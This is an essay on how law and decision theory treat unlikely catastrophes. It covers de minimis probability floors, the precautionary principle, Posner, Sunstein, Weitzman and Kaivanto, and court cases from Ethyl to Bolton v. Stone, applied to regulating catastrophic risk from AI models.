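A disaster counts for less as it becomes less likely, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. Officials can't calculate everything, though, so ignoring risks below some probability might be a reasonable shortcut. Adler accepts this but points out that nobody has worked out which shortcuts save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause.

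Ignoring a very small risk sometimes takes regulators more effort than it saves, because they must first show that the risk is small. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FDA could call the risks from the two dyes trivial only after elaborate animal tests and a full risk assessment. Banning the dyes would have been less work.

People also ignore small risks in everyday life. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of someone who sets off in a car without thinking about a fatal accident. But drivers benefit from taking that risk, and a cutoff based on probability alone doesn't account for benefits. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette with another person's life, using a bomb that has a one-in-10-million chance of exploding. If the bomb killed the victim, few people would accept the low odds as an excuse.

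Another reason for a cutoff applies specifically to enormous harms. The worry from the benzene case was that a bad enough imagined outcome could justify almost any rule. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In the usual story, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises something so good, or threatens something so bad, that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money.

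The seriousness of the problem depends on which people the regulator counts. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today is 0.008 expected deaths, which a regulator could ignore without any special rule. If the regulator also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths and would outrank most of what a safety agency does.

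A probability floor solves the mugging problem, but a very low one is enough. A floor of one in a billion would exclude the one-in-a-trillion threat, so the problem doesn't justify a floor of 1 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the same objection by arguing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Skeptics who dispute those probabilities are arguing about the evidence, not about whether tiny risks should count.

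Physicists have had an argument of this kind over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One team calculated that the chance was at most about 2 in 100 million, roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that limit meant up to 120 expected deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that such a risk is negligible only if the expected toll is considerably less than one death. The leader of the physicists' panel thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

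It is also hard to be sure that a probability really is so small. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) splits the chance of a disaster X according to whether the safety argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is only one chance in 10,000 that the collider's safety argument contains a serious error, an estimate the paper considers generous. To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong would have to be under 0.15 percent, and hardly anyone claims to know that chance. An agency that exempts a technology because its calculated risk is one in a billion is relying mostly on the calculation being correct.

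### Dividing up a risk

A risk can fall below a cutoff because someone has divided it into small enough pieces. This is the main objection in Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. About ten of them will die, and at least one almost certainly will. If these people live in 1,000 towns of 10,000 and each town decides for itself, the expected number of deaths in each town is only 0.01. Every town might reasonably ignore the chemical, even though about ten people would die across all the towns.

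Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the obvious remedy, judging the risk to the whole population at once, would defeat the purpose of a cutoff, which is to save work. A regulator would have to consider everyone exposed, now and in the future, along with the other chemicals that companies are likely to introduce, and no real official can do that.

The same problem arises with AI models. Imagine a law that ignores any model with less than a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. There are 20 models in use, each with a 0.5 percent chance, so all of them pass. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

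1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years it is about 63 percent.

The yearly chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the models fail independently. It stays at 0.5 percent if all 20 models share one flaw and can only fail together, but rises to 10 percent if no two ever fail in the same year. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, because developers use similar training methods and data. A shared flaw makes a catastrophe in any one year less likely, but 20 models failing at once could do far more damage than one.

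A developer could also exploit the limit. If a model's risk depends on how much people use it, the developer could replace one model that has a 5 percent risk with ten specialized versions at about 0.5 percent each. The total risk would hardly change, but no version would reach the 1 percent limit.

Another objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson applies only to rules that ignore small risks completely. They describe two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. Under a rule that ignores the extra risk, the paints are equally good, which is clearly wrong. An AI law with such a rule would give a developer no reason to adopt a safeguard against an unlikely catastrophe, even if the safeguard were free.

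### Limits on the total

Some defenders of cutoffs think these objections ask too much of a practical tool. Two of them, Aven and Seif, call the de minimis principle "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith would keep a cutoff but base it on how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers them and suggests some modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The proposal would be hard to apply to AI, because people who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe would probably also disagree about whether it would be abnormal.

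Limiting the total is a more direct answer to the problem of small risks adding up. A legislature could decide that all AI models together may carry no more than a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, then divide that 1 percent among them. With 20 independent models and equal shares, each could have a risk of about 0.05 percent, a tenth of what each had in the example. Splitting a model into ten versions would no longer help, because all ten would have to fit within the original model's share. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's criterion for combined dose also limited a total, though it added up exposures across people, not technologies.

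A risk budget for AI would require a probability of catastrophe for every model, with the same time period and definition of catastrophe used throughout. These figures are mostly unavailable. The regulator would also have to estimate how likely the models are to fail together, since wrongly assuming that failures are independent could make the total risk seem too high or too low.

The regulator would need authority over every model that counts toward the total risk budget, including foreign ones. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to manage, because copies stay in use and keep counting against the budget after the developer withdraws the original. If 20 models already fill the budget, the regulator must either refuse a 21st or have the other 20 made safer. Dividing the budget equally would be simple, but it would give a chatbot that few people need the same allowance as a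 model that finds new medicines.

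## The case for precaution against catastrophic harm

Regulators who wait for proof of a significant risk, or ignore every risk below some small probability, may do nothing about a disaster until it happens. The best-known alternative is the precautionary principle, under which protection need not wait for scientific certainty. One motive for it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, is that decision-makers have disregarded early warnings in the past and allowed avoidable damage.

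### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares three of them, from least to most strict.

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. If there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone "cost-effective measures". The strong version is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, leaves out costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, presented the super-strong version to a US Senate committee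 in 2002. He wanted a ban on risky activities "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

Blackwelder's standard amounts to requiring 100 percent certainty of safety, which no technology could meet. The far more modest Rio version requires that the damage be serious or irreversible, but it doesn't specify how likely the damage must be to count as a threat. European courts and officials have had to work that out.

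### An evidence floor in EU law

The EU treaties require precaution in environmental policy but don't define it. Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), EU institutions can act once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives them "reasonable grounds for concern" that a product may be more dangerous than the EU's chosen level of protection allows. They don't need to estimate a probability first, and they should consider minority views from credible and reputable scientists. The Commission also cited a World Trade Organization dispute over growth hormones. A panel had decided that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk, which would have set a minimum probability, but the organization's appeals body rejected that interpretation.

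The guidelines rule out arbitrary decisions. Measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, then review the measures as the science develops. They can impose a ban, fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing.

Two court cases about animal feed tested these ideas. In December 1998 the EU withdrew its authorization for four antibiotics used to make farm animals grow faster. The same drugs could treat infections in people, and officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance on. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, the largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, each challenged the ban on its drug.

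Pfizer had a respectable scientific case. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reports that the EU's committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned virginiamycin. The committee thought a full risk assessment was impossible until someone measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Danish officials then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee thought it added nothing. Danish doctors were not yet using virginiamycin's class of antibiotics on people.

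The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer and Alpharma on the same day in 2002. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it held that EU institutions need not wait until the "reality and seriousness" of a risk are fully apparent, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern. In the Pfizer case, Segnana explains, the institutions could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. The court also took into account that resistance to antibiotics is virtually irreversible.

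The ban on acting against hypothetical risks also sets a minimum threshold, but for evidence rather than probability. It can allow action against a well-documented risk of one in a million but rule out action against a harm that some people consider 10 percent likely, if they have no data to support that estimate.

The institutions consider probability at the next step, when they decide how much risk society should accept. The Court of First Instance called this level the "critical probability threshold". It has no fixed value, and the institutions can consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. They can therefore act on a lower probability when the harm is worse. Judges will intervene only if the institutions misuse their power, clearly exceed their discretion or make a manifest error.

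Precaution can also require EU institutions to refuse approval. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden brought studies showing that users' exposure could exceed the legal limit. Solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts about safety was enough to rule out approval, even though it did not settle the scientific question.

For an AI catastrophe, much would depend on what a court accepted as scientific data. The rat study supplied laboratory evidence about one link in a causal chain, and a controlled test of whether a model helps novices with a step in making a pathogen would be similar. What would count as data is less clear for the fear that some future system will escape human control, since the system doesn't exist. A court might accept an argument from the behavior of current models, or it might call that conjecture.

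### Posner's expected-cost argument

The European approach lets a government act without an estimate of how probable the harm is. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wanted governments to use probabilities wherever they could. In a 2004 book on catastrophic risks, he argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending money to guard against unlikely disasters, as long as officials multiply the probability of a disaster by its full cost.

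Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered conservative. A one-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction would then have an expected cost of $60 million a year. He applied this reasoning to particle colliders, whose scientific benefits would have to exceed the expected cost of destroying the world.

The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so $600 trillion comes to $100,000 each. American agencies commonly used figures of several million dollars. At $6 million a life, the same one-in-10-million chance would have an expected cost of $3.6 billion a year.

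Posner knew that many of the probabilities were guesses, so he suggested looking for a "tolerable window", a range of spending in which the benefits clearly exceed the costs on any reasonable assumption. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, similarly argues that a government should adopt a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, even if it doesn't know the probabilities. But this method fails if the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction, because the decision then depends on the unknown probability.

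### Choosing the least bad worst case

Cass Sunstein's catastrophic harm precautionary principle calls for strong measures against potentially catastrophic harms when regulators can't assign probabilities to them. Such cases are an extreme form of deep uncertainty, which exists when experts disagree about probabilities or how to estimate them.

The principle relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, following maximin means taking B. But if you knew the chance of being shot was one in 10 million, you might prefer A.

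The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only when people cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic.

Gardiner's added requirement that threats be realistic brings back a minimum probability. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. The minimum can be very low, but someone has to decide which threats fall below it, and people who disagree about AI often disagree about which ones do.

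In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it will probably make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may reach the same result, either because the worst case is fairly likely or because it is so bad that its expected cost is high. The third is when nobody can assign probabilities. The fourth involves "fat tails", the subject of an argument by the economist Martin Weitzman.

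### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman published his dismal theorem in a 2009 paper about climate change. He argued that under some assumptions, the expected benefit of protecting against a catastrophe is infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer.

The argument starts with how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have become poor. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's, so that c = 0.1 means people have lost 90 percent. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is then worth

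1/cᵃ

where a measures aversion to risk. If a = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and a hundred times as much to people who have lost 90 percent. To decide how much to give up today for a guaranteed extra unit in the future, society takes the average of 1/cᵃ over all possible futures. (This ignores the usual discount for delay.)

The average is finite if consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, because as losses grow, their probability then falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises.

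But nobody knows the width of the curve for a situation that has never happened. People have to estimate it from limited data, and the true curve might be wider than they think. When Weitzman averaged over the possible widths, he got a curve with fat tails, on which the probability of extreme losses shrinks much more slowly. As losses grow on this curve, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of an extra dollar becomes infinite.

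As an invented example, suppose a = 2, the chance of losing 90 percent of consumption is one in a million, and the chance of a worse loss shrinks slowly as the loss grows.

| Consumption left | Probability | Value of an extra unit | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 16 million | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 81 million | 1 million | 0.01 |
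| 1/10,000 | 1 in 256 million | 100 million | 0.4 |
| 1/100,000 | 1 in 625 million | 10 billion | 16 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 770 |

Each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell by a factor of 1,000 at every row, the column would add up to about 0.00011.

Nobody can live on a millionth of today's consumption, so the sum has to stop somewhere. Weitzman accepted this and set a lower limit on consumption, which he tied to the value people place on survival. The limit makes the total finite, but also largely determines its size. In the table, stopping at a hundredth of today's consumption gives a total of about 0.0007, while stopping at a ten-thousandth gives about 0.4, more than 500 times as much. A probability floor has a similar effect. A law that ignored anything less likely than one in 100 million would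 drop the last three rows, which contain nearly all of the total.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus pointed out that people with such preferences would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, which real people don't do. The probability distribution also has to have a fat enough tail, and many plausible distributions don't. Finally, society must be unable to learn about the danger and change course in time.

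Nordhaus's objections undermine the claim of infinite expected losses. They do less to weaken Weitzman's more practical point that a cost-benefit result can depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes for which there is little data. For AI, the condition about learning may matter most. Governments have time to respond to a harm that builds up over decades but might not have time to respond to a sudden one, so people who expect AI to improve slowly have more reason to side with Nordhaus. Whether losses from AI have fat tails is also unknown.

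### Objections to precaution

Critics often complain that precaution forbids everything. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that every option carries risks, so a consistent version would rule out "every imaginable step, including no step at all". The phase-out of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer illustrates this. Kaivanto writes that manufacturers replaced them with chemicals that did little or no damage to ozone, but some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals and some cost much more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also contributed to global warming.

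Limiting the principle to catastrophes avoids most of this problem, because delaying a new product rarely risks millions of deaths. AI may be an exception. If a delayed system could have stopped a terrible pandemic, both releasing it and delaying it have catastrophic worst cases, and maximin can't be used to choose between them without more information about how bad or likely each one is. Sunstein also asks what a society should do about 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might each be catastrophic. Eliminating the worst case for all of them could take more money than the society has.

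Another objection is that precaution rewards speculation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that "speculative concerns" about AI should not hold back "concrete benefits". EU courts address this objection by requiring scientific support, and Gardiner does so by requiring a realistic threat. Neither test prevents mistakes. Gardiner considered genetically modified crops a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look "badly out of date". Precaution would have meant giving up cheap food or low-carbon electricity to prevent catastrophes that now seem much less plausible.

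The most damaging objection to applying maximin to AI is that people would lose AI's benefits. Rawls's second condition requires people to care very little about what they give up, and hardly anyone thinks that about AI, which could bring large gains in health, safety and income. Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate these gains. He responds by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can sometimes answer both questions without any probabilities. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss would be foolish. If the possible loss is human extinction and avoiding it only requires a few months of safety testing, maximin looks much more reasonable.

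Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk, who would refuse any gamble that could end terribly, however good the odds. Sunstein replies that this assumes the odds are known. But he concedes that people are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities, and that the objection has some force if they know the chance of disaster falls within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. Someone who can place the risk from AI in such a range should probably use Posner's method instead. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

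### Permit, wait or forbid

Kaivanto gives precaution a more exact form, using a statistical method called signal detection theory. A regulator can make two mistakes, forbidding a harmless technology or permitting a harmful one. The regulator should compare the expected cost of each:

R = [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [cost of wrongly forbidding ÷ cost of wrongly permitting]

The costs include lost benefits and any new dangers that the restriction creates. A test then gives the technology a danger score. Scores vary randomly, with an average of 0 for harmless technologies and d for harmful ones, so a larger d means a better test. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the regulator should forbid anything that scores above

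x* = (ln R)/d + d/2

When R is very small, x* is so low that almost any result would lead to a ban, so the regulator gains nothing by waiting for more tests. When R is very large, almost any result would lead to approval. In between, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

Suppose a technology has a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful and d = 1:

| Cost of wrongly permitting, compared with wrongly forbidding | R | Cutoff score x* | Best decision |
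|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 7.4 | Permit now |
| 1,000 times as high | About 1 | 0.5 | Wait and monitor |
| 1 million times as high | About 0.001 | −6.4 | Forbid now |

The same 0.1 percent chance can justify any of the three decisions, because the test weighs probability against severity and sets no fixed probability floor. If harm is a thousand times less likely but a thousand times as severe, R stays almost the same. Kaivanto derives something like a de minimis level from the model, but it changes with the consequences of mistakes and the quality of the science.

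Better tests can allow a regulator to monitor a technology instead of banning it. In the last row, a harmless technology has less than one chance in 10 billion of scoring below −6.4 and passing. If d rises from 1 to 3, the cutoff becomes about −0.8 and a harmless technology has a 21 percent chance of passing. A regulator who worries about catastrophe and a company that wants approval therefore both have a reason to pay for better evaluations.

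If people think the tests are worthless, d is zero for them and the middle option disappears. They will want to forbid the technology if R is below 1 and permit it if R is above 1. Kaivanto suggests that distrust of scientists could polarize the AI debate in this way, even among people who reason correctly from their own estimates.

The model also supports an innovation principle, which industry groups in Europe have promoted since 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. Its weak form requires regulators to assess how a rule would affect innovation. A regulator can follow both this and weak precaution, because each requires counting all the costs of a wrong decision. The strong versions of the two principles conflict because their supporters refuse to trade off what they want to protect. For someone who gives extinction an infinite cost, R is zero at any probability above zero, so they would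 always forbid the activity.

Each possible restriction has its own R. Wrongly requiring a month of testing does far less harm than wrongly banning a model, so a risk too small to justify a ban may still justify the testing. Kaivanto would then apply an ordinary cost-benefit test to the restrictions that remain and choose the best one.

### Precaution for frontier models

The model is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI systems, the ones that worry people most. Regulators could test a narrow product in a "sandbox", a supervised trial limited in length and number of users, and learn the consequences of mistakes. Kaivanto thinks this won't work for general-purpose systems because nobody can list all their legitimate and malicious uses, or the harm each might cause. Without that information, a regulator can't calculate R.

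*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favors AI regulation based on Sunstein's principle, but the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, opposes general precautionary rules for generative models. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that such rules suit older AI systems built to analyze large datasets, and that governments should instead regulate particular uses of generative models.

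Regulating uses works well for a medical chatbot or a hiring tool, where a regulator can identify the user, the likely mistakes and the people they would hurt. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Someone who uses a general-purpose model to make a biological weapon won't apply for approval, and the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach beforehand. Weak precaution would allow a government to require testing and security from that developer if there is credible evidence of the danger, but it would not by itself justify banning the model.

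## The case that courts already trade probability against severity

Under Kaivanto's model, a regulator can act on a very small chance of harm if the harm would be bad enough. American and British judges reached a similar rule decades earlier, in cases about leaded gasoline, nuclear waste and a cricket ball. If those cases state the general rule, laws against "danger" or "unreasonable risk" set no minimum probability of harm and already cover unlikely catastrophes.

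### Leaded gasoline and the meaning of "endanger"

The best-known statement of the rule comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Refiners had been adding lead to gasoline since 1923 to raise its octane rating, and by the 1970s about 90 percent of American gasoline contained it. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

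Lead is toxic at high concentrations, and cars emitted about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so the EPA thought it virtually impossible to say how much airborne lead was dangerous. In 1973 it found "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

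Refiners and makers of lead additives sued and initially won. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a three-judge panel read the Act to require a factual showing that car emissions add a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount causes a significant health hazard. The full court reheard the case and upheld the limits five to four.

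The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that danger doesn't require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that harm had to be at least probable. He wrote that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so either a small chance of great harm or a large chance of lesser harm can count.

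Wright relied on *Reserve Mining* (1975), in which another appeals court had considered a company's dumping of asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, where nearby towns got their drinking water. The judges had only an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing the fibers caused cancer, yet they found that the waste endangered health. Wright attributed this finding to the gravity of cancer and concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

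Taken literally, that is the expected-harm test, p ≥ k/S. Wright never gave a value for k, and he probably didn't mean the phrase as mathematics. He wanted each case decided on its facts, which makes the test flexible but makes it hard for a company to predict which remote risks count.

*Ethyl* established the reciprocal test, but it is weaker authority for tail risks than its most quoted sentences suggest. The EPA had found a significant risk of lead poisoning, so the judges didn't have to decide how small a chance could be enough, and a footnote expressly leaves that open. Another footnote confines the trade-off between probability and severity "to reasonable limits". Its example is a 1975 decision that allowed the government to give the worst class of nuclear reactor accident minimal attention in an environmental study because the court considered such an accident so improbable.

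The four dissenters thought the EPA's evidence was poor even under the majority's test. One of them quoted a concession in an internal EPA memo that none of the cited studies directly implicated lead from car exhaust "as being responsible for the harming of any human being". But later evidence supported the EPA's decision to act before it had proof. A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

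### The greenhouse-gas finding

Congress relied heavily on *Ethyl* when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. The EPA must now set standards for vehicle emissions if they add to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA (2009), known as the endangerment finding, applied those words to greenhouse gases. The agency described a "sliding scale" of likelihood and severity, and wrote that it could find endangerment from a catastrophic harm "even if the likelihood is small".

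The EPA's statement of the reciprocal test is about as clear as any American agency has made. But the EPA accepted that it had to avoid "speculative inquiries" and that it still bore the burden of proof. It also didn't need to rely on unlikely catastrophes, because it had a large body of research on effects it considered likely. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), it repeated Wright's language and did not require a numerical threshold.

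EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the finding for vehicles and repealed all greenhouse-gas standards for them, effective April 20, 2026. The agency acted on legal grounds, without making a new scientific finding. It concluded that the Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had not clearly authorized EPA to set climate policy.

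Two of the EPA's other arguments could apply to any kind of catastrophe. The agency now equates "may reasonably be anticipated" with foreseeability in the law of causation, and it argues that a danger becomes harder to reasonably anticipate as the number of causal links grows. On this reading, severity can't make up for a long causal chain. A biological attack planned with an AI model would involve a fairly long chain, because someone has to decide to misuse the model, make the pathogen and release it.

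The EPA also argues that regulation would be futile, which again raises the problem of dividing up a risk. It calculated that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them, and called this effect de minimis. In 2009 it had estimated that these vehicles produced 4.3 percent of the world's emissions, but said that every contributor "must do their part".

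Harvard's environmental and energy law program (EELP) lists several lawsuits against the repeal of the EPA's endangerment finding, including one by 24 states. Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained in mid-August that the court still had no schedule for briefs on the main legal questions. The repeal left separate findings for stationary sources and aircraft engines in place, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. But Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court.* (2026) reported in September that the EPA was turning to power plants. Harvard EELP expects that if the courts accept the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act, future administrations will be unable to use the Act to regulate greenhouse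 gases.

The repeal doesn't overrule *Ethyl*, and the EPA still acknowledges that courts have read the Act as precautionary. A judge could accept everything in the 2026 rule and still apply *Ethyl*'s sliding scale of probability and severity to a toxic chemical that people breathe.

### Environmental review of remote disasters

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking or approving them. Under NEPA regulations from 1978, an agency with gaps in its information had to include a worst-case analysis. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality replaced that requirement in 1986. Its new rule treated catastrophic effects as reasonably foreseeable "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on "pure conjecture".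 Like the EU courts in the animal feed cases, the council set a minimum standard of evidence but no minimum probability.

Most of the important court cases involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit reviewed the license for a plant near Philadelphia. The NRC had refused to consider design changes that might limit the damage from a severe accident, because it had already concluded in a general policy statement that such accidents posed no undue risk. The court ordered the NRC to consider the changes because complying with safety law did not excuse it from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and it had not shown that the risk at Limerick was too remote to study. But the court let the NRC leave sabotage out of its analysis, since nobody had offered a workable way to estimate that risk.

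In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the NRC argued that studying the effects of a terrorist attack on spent fuel storage at California's Diablo Canyon plant would be pointless because it couldn't calculate the chance of one. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a risk can be real even if nobody can quantify it, and noting that the NRC was already strengthening security against such attacks. Three years later, the Third Circuit declined to follow this decision in a case about a New Jersey plant because it considered the attackers, rather than the license, the legal cause of any damage. Courts could disagree in the same way about AI misuse.

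*New York v. NRC* (2012) comes closest to ruling out a probability floor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded that nuclear plants could safely store spent fuel for 60 years after their licenses expired. It dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely without examining the damage they would cause. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency must normally consider both probability and consequences, and may skip the consequences only if the harm is so remote and speculative that its effective probability is zero.

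The opponents won a study of the consequences, but it did not change the NRC's conclusion. The NRC found that a pool fire could be disastrous but, after weighting the damage by its low probability, still classified the environmental impact as small. The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 2016. Opponents also won a study of an attack at Diablo Canyon, but the NRC again kept its conclusion, finding no significant impact and letting the storage go ahead.

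The 1986 rule is no longer in force, because the council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The statute is still in force, and since 2023 it has expressly required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects", but it doesn't mention improbable catastrophes. Each agency can decide whether to keep the 1986 language in its own procedures.

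*New York v. NRC* survives the repeal because the court based it on the statute and earlier cases. Its practical force is weaker after *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Supreme Court reinstated the approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah. The Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far to pursue indirect effects and how much detail to include. It also said that a flawed study does not necessarily invalidate an approval. *Seven County* was about oil wells and refineries that the railway might serve, so the Court had no reason to discuss unlikely disasters. An agency could still lose if it entirely ignored the consequences of such a disaster, but if it covered them in a few reasoned pages, it would be much less likely to lose than in 2012.

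NEPA also applies only to federal actions, so it doesn't require any study from a company that releases an AI model without needing federal permission or money.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence law applies to private companies, and one version of it multiplies probability by severity. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone aboard depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

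B < P × L

In invented scenario D, an event with a yearly probability of 0.001 percent would kill 10 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion, so P × L is $1 billion a year. A company that could remove the risk for less than that would be negligent if it didn't. If a safeguard removed only a tenth of the risk, the company should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on it. Even for scenario E, a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, the formula justifies spending up to $80 million a year to remove the risk.

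British judges have been less mathematical. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground in Manchester and injured Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. Balls had reached the road about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords found that the cricket club could have foreseen such an injury but had not been negligent, because the chance was so small that a reasonable person would have disregarded it. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought the seriousness of the likely injury mattered as well as its probability.

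Reid returned to the question in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966). A ship had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged two other vessels. Furnace oil is hard to ignite on water, so a fire was unlikely, but the ship's operators were still liable. Reid explained that under *Bolton*, people need a good reason to ignore a small risk, such as the expense of preventing it. Here the crew could have stopped the leak easily and at no cost. He still allowed people to ignore possibilities that a reasonable person would consider far-fetched.

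*The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* is a closer match than *Bolton* for an AI developer that skips a cheap safeguard against a remote disaster. The developer would presumably argue that the disaster was far-fetched, and the case would then depend on the evidence that it was a real possibility.

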